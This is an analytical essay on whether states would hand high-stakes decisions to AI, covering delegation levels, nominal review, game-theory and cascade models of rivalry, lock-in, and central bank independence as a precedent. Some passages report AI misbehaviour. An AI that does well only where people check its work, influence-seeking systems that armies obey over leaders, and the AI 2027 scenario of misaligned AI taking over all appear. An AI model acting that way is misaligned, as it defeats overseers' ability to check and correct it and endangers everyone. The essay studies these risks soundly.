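# Whether governments would hand high-stakes decisions to AI, and how rivalry could spread the practice

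## The argument that states would hand decisions to AI

Officials have long used computers to help with the many decisions governments make about people. Delegation begins when an AI system gets a say in a decision that an official used to make, whether it only offers advice or has full authority. Most delegation is trivial, but some involves high-stakes decisions, which can take away a person's life, liberty or livelihood, or commit a state to war or to a lasting policy. Several writers on the risks of AI have argued that states will hand over these decisions as the technology improves, because machines are cheaper and faster than officials or because a rival has already done it. They also argue that each state that does so will make it harder for the others to hold back.

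This differs from the better-known worry that an AI system might seize power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If the staff of a ministry can no longer work out why they stopped a family's income, or how to restart it, they have lost control in this sense, even if no AI tried to take it from them.

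### From advice to full authority

A welfare office might have to decide whether to stop a woman's housing benefit because the tax office has a record of more income than she declared. The welfare office can use an AI system in four ways, each of which leaves its staff with less to do.

1. **The system advises.** It compares the two records and suggests stopping the payment. The caseworker can phone the woman, learn that the extra income was a one-off redundancy payment, and ignore the suggestion.
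2. **A person must approve.** The system prepares the decision and the letter, but nothing happens until the caseworker signs. Specialists call this a *human in the loop*.
3. **The system acts unless stopped.** The payment will end on Friday unless a supervisor intervenes. This is a *human on the loop*.
4. **The system acts alone.** The payment ends, and the woman finds out from her bank balance. An appeal may still reach a person, but only after the money has gone.

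*Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper on how people and artificial agents share decisions, uses the same vocabulary, with "out of the loop" for the last arrangement. Engineers have a finer scale of ten levels, which *A Foundation of Automation for Future Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the American defence information centre HDIAC, adapts from Parasuraman and colleagues. Four levels are enough to show who must act before the benefit stops. The big change comes between the second and the third. At the second level a caseworker must sign the letter before the benefit stops, so if the office is overworked, unsigned letters pile up and the claimant keeps getting paid, whereas at the third the benefit stops unless a supervisor objects, so the same overwork means she loses the money.

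A government can also be at one level in law and another in practice. Suppose the caseworker has 300 letters to sign in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. This is *nominal review*, in which a person formally approves a decision but has too little time, information or power to change it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes the problem worse. A caseworker with this bias may sign the letter even with the redundancy slip on the desk. Researchers have tried to measure the size of the bias in experiments.

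Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, explains nominal review with cases from imperial China. Tang emperors found their civil service too slow for military orders and had palace eunuchs carry the messages instead. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to speed up some reports and delay others. This let them determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent, although he still formally made every decision. Software that ranks files and drafts decisions is in the same position. Niu argues that depending on it can be rational, because approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that higher state capacity and more digital administration are associated with fewer publicly visible AI failures. Niu considers this consistent with capable administrations dealing with their failures out of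 public view. However, the same pattern would appear if those administrations had fewer failures, so the argument rests more on the historical mechanism than on the statistics.

### Three claims and two motives

The argument contains three claims that can fail separately. The first is that a state with capable AI would delegate high-stakes decisions to it. The second is that other states would follow in a *cascade*, where each delegation makes the next more likely. The third is that withdrawal would be hard because of *lock-in*, meaning that after some years taking the authority back has become too expensive or too slow to be practical. For example, a welfare ministry might automate its benefit decisions to save on salaries, and no other country might follow. Or a dozen countries might copy it, then all stop using the system after a lost court case.

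The motives of efficiency and rivalry also need separating, because different things would remove them. A ministry with a backlog would want faster decisions even if its country had no rivals. Rivalry can lead a government to delegate even when it would rather leave the decision with its officers, because of *competitive pressure*, the disadvantage a state suffers, or believes it suffers, if a rival delegates and it does not. A court or parliament can overrule a ministry that only wants to save money, but it has a harder time overruling one that says the enemy is ahead, because only some assurance about the enemy would address that concern.

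*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about states at length and lists geopolitical competition and administrative efficiency as distinct incentives. It adds that AI's obedience appeals to rulers who care more about stability than about other values, because AI systems, provided somebody can control them, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy their superiors out of personal conviction.

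Official documents can blend these motives. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), a defence paper about people and machines deciding jointly, describes the growing use of such teams as "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". Ministers can debate whether the change is desirable, but calling it inevitable implies that they have no choice to make. The stated reason is that operational data now arrive faster and in larger quantities than people can process. Teaming keeps a person involved, but people who cannot keep up with the data will also struggle to check the machine's analysis of them. The reasoning that supports the second level of the ladder therefore also supports moving to the third.

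Governments may be slow to hand decisions to AI if efficiency is the only motive. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. The system was only advising, the lowest level of the ladder, so the case counts against the idea that ministries would rush to follow AI advice. It might also tempt an impatient finance minister to bypass the department and let the system cancel the firms' registrations itself.

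### Why states have needed their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why states serve their citizens. They suspect that elections, the visible reason, may matter less than states' dependence on people to pay taxes, staff the economy and the administration, and fight. A government that wanted an educated workforce had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army from the general population had a reason to extend political rights. Autocrats also needed people, at least to staff the security services, and those people could refuse an order or join a coup.

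The argument uses *rentier states*, which live mostly on outside income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Where a government taxes little, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Automation could put every state in a similar position. If AI systems do most of the work, revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages. If they do much of the policing and soldiering, a government has less reason to fear that its own forces will disobey. If they also draft and interpret the law, citizens may need an AI even to find out what the rules are. Parliament would still sit and the people would still be sovereign in name, but politicians would ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law says.

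This argument concerns the long run and depends on AI replacing most human labour. Oil never replaced soldiers, so the comparison with oil may understate the effect if AI does replace most workers. Until then, a state that automates its welfare decisions still depends on taxing its citizens' wages, so the argument does little to explain why a ministry would delegate decisions in the first place. It is more useful for explaining why a government might not take that authority back. When a system harms people, they can normally put pressure on a government that needs their taxes and labour. If the government stops needing them, an important source of pressure to reverse the delegation disappears.

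An earlier version of the idea appears in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden coup, "going out with a whimper", in which machine learning makes institutions very good at hitting targets they can measure but not much better at achieving what people want. Police forces, for example, would reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing reports. He expected that some states might slow their adoption of AI and would then fall behind economically and militarily, an example of the rivalry motive. In a part of the essay about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, he also imagined leaders who keep their nominal authority but one day find that the army ignores an order. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar outcome without assuming such systems.

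Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats the process as the baseline outcome because he expects people to voluntarily give AI systems more and more power. He expects this even if developers solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users and developers intend.

### Why would the people at the top lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, disputes that stronger claim. Its author accepts that citizens whose labour has no value may well lose their hold on the state, and that AI will end up doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions, but doubts that the people in charge would lose power too. The author estimates that only dozens of people control the few leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can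 have a truthful, superintelligent adviser that warns them where their present course leads. They also deal with one another repeatedly, and game theory allows stable cooperation under those conditions, even between rivals who would cheat each other if they met only once. The author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

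The notes also argue for handing decisions to AI, on the grounds that people are selfish and often incompetent, aligned AI could decide better, and refusing its help might be a grave mistake. They also argue that because the process is gradual, governments could deal with problems as they appear.

Replying in the comments beneath the notes, Kulveit mainly asked whom the systems would be aligned *to*. He argued that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the people in office will merely approve its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. He pointed to Britain, where officials do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. Another commenter thought the comparison didn't help Kulveit's case, since English kings did not lose their power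 quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. The notes' author asked why officeholders who can see this coming would not change the AI's goals.

Part of the answer is that human review can be nominal. A minister may have every right to change a system's goals and still depend on that system to summarize what those goals have led to. A truthful adviser would end that dependence, so it matters a great deal whether leaders want one. The author spends a few paragraphs arguing against the position, imagining states that prefer AI that flatters their motives, and rival countries that fail to agree on training an AI together because neither will let the other's AI inspect its training data and code. The author finds this more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely.

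The objection is much weaker if AI systems are misaligned, as the author also accepts. If an AI does well where people can check its work and less well elsewhere, competition could push states to hand it power despite its known faults. A benefits system run by such an AI would look excellent on processing times and on the files auditors sample, but nobody would know much about the rest.

Even if the objection is right, it casts doubt only on the idea that *everyone* loses power, and most of the claim about delegation survives. A few leaders who keep firm control of AI systems and use them to decide who receives benefits and who goes to prison have still delegated high-stakes decisions, and everyone below them has lost the officials who might have refused to go along. The author's remark about time is harder to dismiss. If harm shows early and governments respond to it, taking decisions back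 from AI is easier than the argument implies. Judging whether this would happen requires evidence about what governments have done.

### Does cheap prediction leave more for people to decide?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) doubt that armies will replace their human decision-makers. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a picture is a tank. Judgment means deciding what is worth achieving and what to sacrifice for it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which should increase the need for the good data and human judgment used with it, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In war, however, reliable data and agreed aims are both scarce.

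In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier statement of the argument, they sorted tasks by the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

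They add that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy adapts by changing the problem, corrupting the data or targeting the people who supply the judgment, and the war drags on. A state that gave up human command for speed could fight worse as a result.

This does not help the woman with the housing benefit, because Goldfarb and Lindsay grant that a machine can carry out a judgment people can specify in advance, such as "Stop the payment if income exceeds the limit." One human decision then covers a very large number of cases. They expect full automation of many logistics and administrative tasks, including civilian ones, and note that automation encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. The underlying economics has the same limit. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) found that in complex environments, the effect of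 better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether better prediction also makes automated decisions possible.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's case is better on war, but it concerns what works, which is not always what governments do. Their table marks targeting with poor data as risky, yet a commander short of time may automate it anyway. The boundary between prediction and judgment is also less firm than in their table. An article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, agrees with them that AI makes human involvement in command more important, but warns that the line between the machine's analysis and the human's decision will blur. Niu's description of current office systems gives a reason to believe this. Those systems rank and summarise the evidence and draft the recommendation, so an officer who only had to tick a box to approve it would have little left to judge.

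Goldfarb and Lindsay may be right that an army with good human judgment beats an automated one over a long war, but a government has to choose before it knows, and its rival may already have automated. A general who believes that the enemy's system picks targets in seconds will find it hard to defend a procedure that takes an hour, whether or not the enemy's system is any good. However, this argument applies only where speed gives a country an advantage over its rivals. No country is harmed when its neighbour cancels housing benefit faster, so if delegation spreads in welfare, it must spread for some other reason, such as saving money or governments copying one another for prestige.

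## How one state's delegation puts pressure on others

Game theory studies choices, like the general's, in which each side's result depends on what both sides decide. We need only a game with two states and a few invented numbers to work out when fear of a rival leads both to delegate.

### A game between two states

Each state can keep a decision with its officials or delegate it to an AI system. If both keep it, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it gains 3 from being faster and its rival loses 4. If both delegate, the advantages cancel. Each state that delegates also bears an expected loss *c*, which is the probability that its system fails multiplied by the damage a failure would do. In the table, state A's score comes first.

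| | B keeps human decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human decision** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 − c |
| **A delegates** | 3 − c, −4 | −c, −c |

Suppose *c* is 2. If B leaves decisions to its officials, A scores 1 by delegating to AI and 0 by not delegating. If B delegates, A scores −2 by delegating and −4 by not delegating. A does better by delegating in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both delegate and score −2 when both could have scored 0. The same happens whenever *c* is below 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither government is foolish or thinks the machine decides better than its officials.

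When *c* is between 3 and 4, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 3.5, delegating alone brings −0.5, which is worse than the 0 a state gets if both hold back, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. But a state that expects its rival to delegate will delegate too, because −3.5 is better than −4. If *p* is the probability that A assigns to B delegating, A expects 3(1 − *p*) − *c* from delegating and −4*p* from holding back, so it delegates when *p* is greater than *c* − 3. With *c* at 3.2, A delegates if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do so, while at 3.9 it would have to be more than 90% sure. When *c* is above 4, neither state delegates, whatever it expects.

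Governments have to guess *c*, and one that guesses 2 when it is actually 5 will delegate and regret it. The loss from falling behind may also differ between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. In the game, such a state would lose more than 4 if it held back while its rival delegated, so it would delegate too at some values of *c* that would deter a stronger country.

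So far each state has suffered only from its own system's failures, but a system that mistakes a neighbour's airliner for a bomber and shoots it down harms both countries. Suppose each system's failures lower both states' scores by *c*. A lone delegator still scores 3 − *c*, its rival now scores −4 − *c*, and if both delegate, each scores −2*c*. The limits of 3 and 4 stay the same, because the harm from B's system falls on A whether or not A delegates and so doesn't affect A's choice. At *c* = 2 both states still delegate, but each now scores −4, so they would gain twice as much as before from an agreement to hold back.

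Some failures can happen only when two automated systems interact, as when air defences respond to each other's moves before an officer can step in. If each state loses a further 3 when both have delegated, then at *c* = 2 a state facing a rival that has delegated now scores −7 by delegating and −6 by holding back, so it holds back. It would still delegate if its rival had not. The danger of a clash therefore discourages a state from following its rival, but gives both states a reason to delegate first.

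### From two states to many

A state with many rivals can see how many have delegated before it decides. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled choices of this kind, using a riot as the main example. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one broken window. Newspapers would report the first riot as the work of a radical crowd and the second as the work of a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

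Suppose ten states have thresholds from 0 to 9, where a state's threshold is the number of others that must delegate before it will. The first state delegates on its own, the second follows because one state has delegated, the third because two have, and so on until all ten have delegated. If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because its parliament has passed a stricter law on automated decisions, the first state still delegates but no other state follows, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

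The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of states that have delegated by time *t* and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less. If 60% of states have delegated, the share that has delegated by the next period will equal the share with a threshold of 60% or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r.

The two-state game suggests where thresholds might come from. A state delegates once *p*, the share of its rivals that have delegated, exceeds *c* − 3. States that expect small losses from failure, with *c* below 3, delegate first. Those with *c* between 3 and 4 delegate only after enough rivals have, and those with *c* above 4 never do. A cascade therefore needs states with a range of values of *c*, without large gaps between the lower values.

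The number of states that have delegated is therefore a poor guide to how much they wanted to. All ten may have delegated even though eight or nine would have preferred that nobody did. It is also possible that several governments are keen to delegate but none is willing to go first. A forecast based on governments' average attitude could miss both outcomes.

The sharp difference between one adopter and ten depends on every state keeping strictly to its threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in this model, a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. A single reluctant state is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks. If nine states are waiting for a second adopter, one of them might delegate early because of an election or an eager minister, and the cascade would resume.

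### Four routes by which a policy spreads

Both models assume that one state's choice changes what the others stand to gain or lose, but policies also spread for other reasons. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four routes and explain how to test for each. One route is competition, which they discuss mainly in terms of trade and investment, though the reasoning also applies to military rivalry. The table applies their scheme to delegation.

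| Route | Why another state delegates | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercion** | A stronger state or a lender demands it | A powerful body wants the policy and has a means of pressing for it, and the countries that depend on that body adopt it |
| **Competition** | A rival's delegation leaves it at a disadvantage | States follow their direct rivals, soonest where the rivalry is closest |
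| **Learning** | Results abroad change officials' beliefs about what works | Adoption rises after measured success elsewhere and falls after failure |
| **Emulation** | Delegation has come to look modern or proper | States follow countries with a shared language or culture, or the advice of expert communities, once the other routes are allowed for |

Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that the states did not influence one another. If a cheap and capable model comes out in March and twenty governments have bought it by December, each may simply have responded to the price. Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the *null hypothesis*, so a researcher who claims that delegation spread from one state to another has to show that conditions inside each country do not predict when it delegated.

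The routes can also combine. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Strang of wealthy countries that cut their public workforces in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts helped the economy and discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped growth. They were learning from evidence, but economists had already persuaded them which conclusion to look for. The same expert communities promoted central bank independence, an earlier form of delegation that spread, as a cure for inflation.

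Emulation can lead a government to adopt a policy it cannot carry out. Many poorer countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose after ratification only in developed countries. A government might likewise announce an AI ministry or an automated court for appearances while its officials keep making the decisions. Counting announcements would then overstate how widely governments had handed authority to AI.

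McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that states also compete through their bureaucracies. McBride expects governments that rebuild their administration around AI to gain a strategic advantage, partly because defence will depend on making better decisions faster, and calls the transformation inevitable. Finance ministers who believe this will feel competitive pressure whether or not it is true. Simmons and colleagues similarly argue that investors' belief that a policy is attractive is enough to make other governments copy it. But they also note that competition works best when a policy has effects in the short to medium term, and a faster benefits office is unlikely to make a country more powerful for many years, if ever. Competition therefore still seems a poor explanation for the spread of automated welfare decisions, though McBride's argument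 is more convincing for defence.

McBride also describes countries that sell their systems abroad. China exports technology for running cities, and many developing countries have built digital services on Indian designs, with encouragement from the United Nations. A ministry might buy such a system because it studied the results, wanted to look modern or found it cheap, and we cannot tell which from the purchase alone.

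*Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0* (Zhang, Hu and Galligan, 2025), the editorial for an issue of *Politics and Governance*, reports some evidence for competition from Zhenyu Wang's study of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Where elites saw stronger technological rivalry with other countries, the state invested more in AI for purposes such as policing, taxation and welfare. We would expect this pattern from competitive pressure, and it extends to domestic administration. However, four countries are a small sample, investment is not the same as handing over decisions, and leaders who want to spend more on AI have a reason to talk up the rivalry. For the same reason, American and British officials' references to rivals in defence of autonomous targeting are weak evidence, since a ministry that wanted the system anyway would make the same argument. Stronger evidence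 would be a state delegating decisions soon after a particular rival did, and only in the areas where the two compete.

### Does rivalry make states less careful?

In the two-state game *c* is fixed, but in practice a government can reduce it by testing a system for longer or giving officers more time to check its output. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects this kind of caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus *s* wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

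If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety when this comes to 1 or more. Here *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. The *enmity* *e* runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ at 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. With five such teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

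More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster becomes more likely when teams know how skilled they are. In the example with two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. A team has reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to cut its precautions if it is leading but can see a rival close behind.

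In the model, developers compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Governments can all delegate targeting decisions at once, and their advantage over each other is usually a matter of degree. The model's exact probabilities therefore do not apply to them, but the effect of enmity probably does. The more a state cares about being beaten, the more reason it has to cut the ten minutes an officer spends checking a target. The result on information points to a risk for arms control, because an inspection that revealed how good one state's system was could lead its rival to cut its own checks. An inspection that only confirmed that officers still approved each strike would carry less of this risk.

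*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a government under this kind of pressure. China steals a model from the leading American company and is soon only months behind. The company then finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee continues because it fears losing the lead. Officials come to rely on the system's successor for advice, and the government gives it a growing role in the economy and the armed forces, partly because China is doing the same with its own AI. Eventually the AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down and returns to an older model that people can monitor more easily.

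The takeover is a separate danger, but the government chose to grant all the authority that led to it. In the game's terms, the committee had evidence that *c* was high and still judged that falling behind would be worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the scenario to illustrate how a stolen model can wipe out a safety advantage and how a faster race leaves less time for diplomacy. The scenario's writers chose its assumptions, including how close China gets, so it explains how such a decision could come about but is not evidence that one is likely.

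### Why taking a decision back gets harder

In Granovetter's simple model, rioters can't leave, so their number can only grow. If states could withdraw freely, a cascade could also reverse. Suppose the first of the ten states, with a threshold of 0, gives up its system for good after a scandal. The state with threshold 9 now sees only eight others and leaves. The state with threshold 8 then sees seven and leaves too, and so on until none is left. Whether a cascade lasts therefore depends on lock-in, which the model assumes and a researcher would have to demonstrate.

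Lock-in can start with lost skills. When software decides benefit claims, a ministry has little reason to train people to decide them, and those who know how will retire or move on. A minister who wants people to decide claims again after ten years has to recruit and train staff while new claims keep arriving.

In war, trained staff may not be enough to keep control, because an army that goes back to a slower procedure gives a faster enemy the advantage. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time as one way to lose control, since someone with the necessary equipment and authority can still run out of time to use them.

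Other institutions also come to depend on the system. Courts accept its records as evidence, the tax office uses its income estimates, and a contractor may be the only one who understands the code. Chin and colleagues point out that when people cannot change a system's working goals, they can also lose the ability to change the higher-level goals that those working goals serve. For example, a parliament might vote to treat people who were overpaid more leniently, then learn that the software cannot apply the new rule for three years.

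The game can include all this as a loss *r* from going back. Suppose that both states have delegated, *c* is 2, and all scores cover the governments' planning period. If they agree to return to human decision, each gains 2 and loses *r*. When *r* is 1, the agreement is worth making. If *r* rises to 3 after years of lost skills and new dependence, even an agreement that both sides are certain to keep is no longer worth making. Governments can help keep *r* low by having some officials continue to decide a sample of cases themselves, although a finance minister may see this as the waste that the system was supposed to remove.

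### What could slow the spread

States often find it hard to copy a rival they admire. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies managed to copy them. AI software is often cheap by military standards because companies have already developed it for civilian customers, so the main obstacle is likely to be organisational. The tax department that received accurate fraud warnings but followed them up late had this problem.

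Horowitz's argument probably applies better to using AI well than to delegating carelessly. An army needs new training, data and doctrine before officers and software can work together. A government that only wants faster decisions can let the software send out decision letters without having staff check them. Poor capacity could therefore slow careful adopters more than careless ones.

Failures abroad might also discourage adoption. In the game, a scandal in one country would lead others to raise their estimate of *c*. If the estimate rises from 2 to 3.5, a state whose rivals have not delegated will hold back. But a state whose rival has already delegated still prefers −3.5 to −4, so a failure can stop a cascade from starting more easily than it can reverse one. A failure also deters other governments only if they hear about it and take it seriously. Niu suggests that capable administrations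 deal with their failures out of public view. If so, other governments would not see much of the evidence. In Lee and Strang's study, governments had the evidence but discounted what did not fit their expectations.

An agreement can change the rival's behaviour directly, and what makes it work depends on *c*. If *c* is between 3 and 4, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reassurance is enough. If *c* is below 3, each would like to cheat, and the agreement works only if the other state detects cheating and responds. With *c* = 2, a ten-year planning period and scores now counted annually, a state that secretly delegates gains 1 a year until its rival discovers it and delegates too, then loses 2 a year. Over the ten years, it loses 17 in total if the rival finds out after one year, but gains 4 if discovery takes eight.

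Early detection will be difficult. Rendall and colleagues, writing about agreements to limit the development of superintelligence, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that it is unclear whether states would accept the monitoring such agreements need. A promise to keep people in charge of a decision may be even harder to check. The same software can advise an officer or act alone depending on a setting, and an inspector who sees an officer press the approval button cannot tell whether the officer seriously reviewed the decision.

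The race to build superintelligence may be partly rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, since it neither talks nor behaves in public as if it were. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had constructed and promoted almost the whole story. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in it. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if it believes it is in a race for supremacy. Rendall and colleagues also cite some evidence on the other side, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

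This criticism is mostly about who builds the most powerful AI. Even if the critics are right about that race, delegation could still spread, because a country with no interest in superintelligence might automate its air defences if its neighbour had. But false claims about rivals can also spread delegation. When *c* is between 3 and 4, a government that wrongly believes its rival has delegated will delegate, which gives the rival a real reason to follow. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear that China may feel compelled to race for superintelligence if the American account of a race takes hold.

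Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks what they gain by dropping safeguards. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead seems too brief to justify a lasting loss of oversight. In the game, a short-lived lead would reduce the lone delegator's gain. If that gain fell from 3 to 1, delegating would be the best choice regardless of what the rival did only when *c* was below 1. For any *c* between 1 and 4, two states that trusted each other could both hold back. However, a rival can match a model in months and still take years to reorganise its army around it. Horowitz's obstacle slows the followers, but it also prolongs the first state's advantage, giving it more reason to delegate.

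## Central bank independence as an earlier delegation that spread

Delegation to AI is too new for anyone to trace its spread across many countries and decades, but researchers have traced the spread of an earlier delegation, the control of interest rates. Since the 1980s, many governments have handed that control to central banks that ministers cannot direct from day to day. Interest rate decisions are high-stakes because a sharp rise can cause people to lose their jobs or homes. Central bankers are people, so the case doesn't show how well AI would decide, but it helps explain why a government would give up a power it values and why other governments would copy it.

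### Why a government would bind itself

Governments have a reason to promise low inflation and then break the promise. If workers believe the promise, they accept modest wage rises. Once they have signed contracts, the government can cut interest rates and let prices rise faster than expected, which makes labour cheaper and leads firms to hire. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the theory in 1977.

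Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The government would like it to be 3%. Its loss is

i² + (u − 3)²

where *i* is the number of points by which inflation exceeds the ideal rate and *u* is the unemployment rate. If people expect ideal inflation and get it, the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If the government instead allows one extra point of inflation, unemployment falls to 4% and the loss is only 1 + 1 = 2, so it breaks its promise. But workers can work this out too, and they ask for higher wages in advance. Expectations rise until inflation is two points too high, where the government no longer gains by adding more. Unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss is 8. The government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

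Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does lets it exceed the ideal by only half a point, and society's loss falls to 4.25.

The drawback appears when there is an unexpected shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. Suppose a shock hits after workers have signed their contracts and is equally likely to raise or lower unemployment by several points. The table gives society's average loss.

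| Who sets interest rates | Average inflation above ideal | No shocks | Shocks of 4 points | Shocks of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 2 | 8 | 16 | 20.5 |
| Rogoff's banker | 0.5 | 4.25 | 15.13 | 21.25 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 4 | 20 | 29 |
| Banker with the government's priorities and a lower inflation target | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16.5 |

After a bad shock of 5 points, Rogoff's banker lets unemployment reach 9%, while the government would have held it to 7.5%. Rogoff therefore concluded that the banker should put a large but finite weight on inflation. The last row comes from a later reply, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, which shows that a central bank with society's own priorities does better than Rogoff's banker if its inflation target is below the ideal rate by the expected overshoot, here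 two points. This holds as long as high unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next.

Here the government gives the decision away because it expects to be tempted to misuse it, not for efficiency or because of rivalry. The arrangement helps only if the government can't easily take the decision back, so lock-in, which is a danger elsewhere, is part of the purpose. A welfare minister might similarly want software to apply the benefit rules so that nobody could ask for generous exceptions before an election.

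### How far the practice spread

*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) tracks central bank laws in 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. The dataset scores each central bank from 0 to 1 on the protection of its senior staff, its objectives, its freedom to make policy and the limits on its lending to the government. It records 426 reforms that affected independence, of which 345 raised the overall score and 74 lowered it. The table shows the reforms in both directions, with a rate adjusted for the growing number of countries.

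| Period | Reforms | Reforms per 100 countries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 67 | 5.4 |
| 1980s | 43 | 2.9 |
| 1990s | 142 | 7.9 |
| 2000s | 90 | 4.8 |
| 2010s | 63 | 3.3 |
| 2020–2023 | 21 | 2.8 |

By the end of the 1990s, most of the world's central banks were legally independent, and since 2010 the average score for legal independence has stayed between 0.58 and 0.6. Countries still differ widely, however. Japan, India and Australia did not have legally independent central banks at the end of 2023, so even large economies could choose not to adopt the practice.

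Most of the reforms in the 1990s peak took place in newly independent and democratising countries. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states all needed central bank laws at about the same time, whether or not they were watching one another. The timing of their reforms is therefore weak evidence of a cascade, in which one country's decision leads to the next. Their choice of similar laws is better evidence, because a new state could have left interest rates with its finance ministry.

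### Why other governments followed

Polillo and Guillén (2005), in *Globalization Pressures and the State*, tested whether countries' ties to the world economy explained the spread of central bank independence during the 1990s. They found that exposure to foreign trade, foreign investment and loans from international lenders made reform more likely, and that governments also imitated other countries. A government that borrows from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may be meeting the lender's demands, while one that wants foreign investment may be trying to look as safe as its competitors. But governments usually turn to the IMF when they are in trouble, and some might have reformed without the loan.

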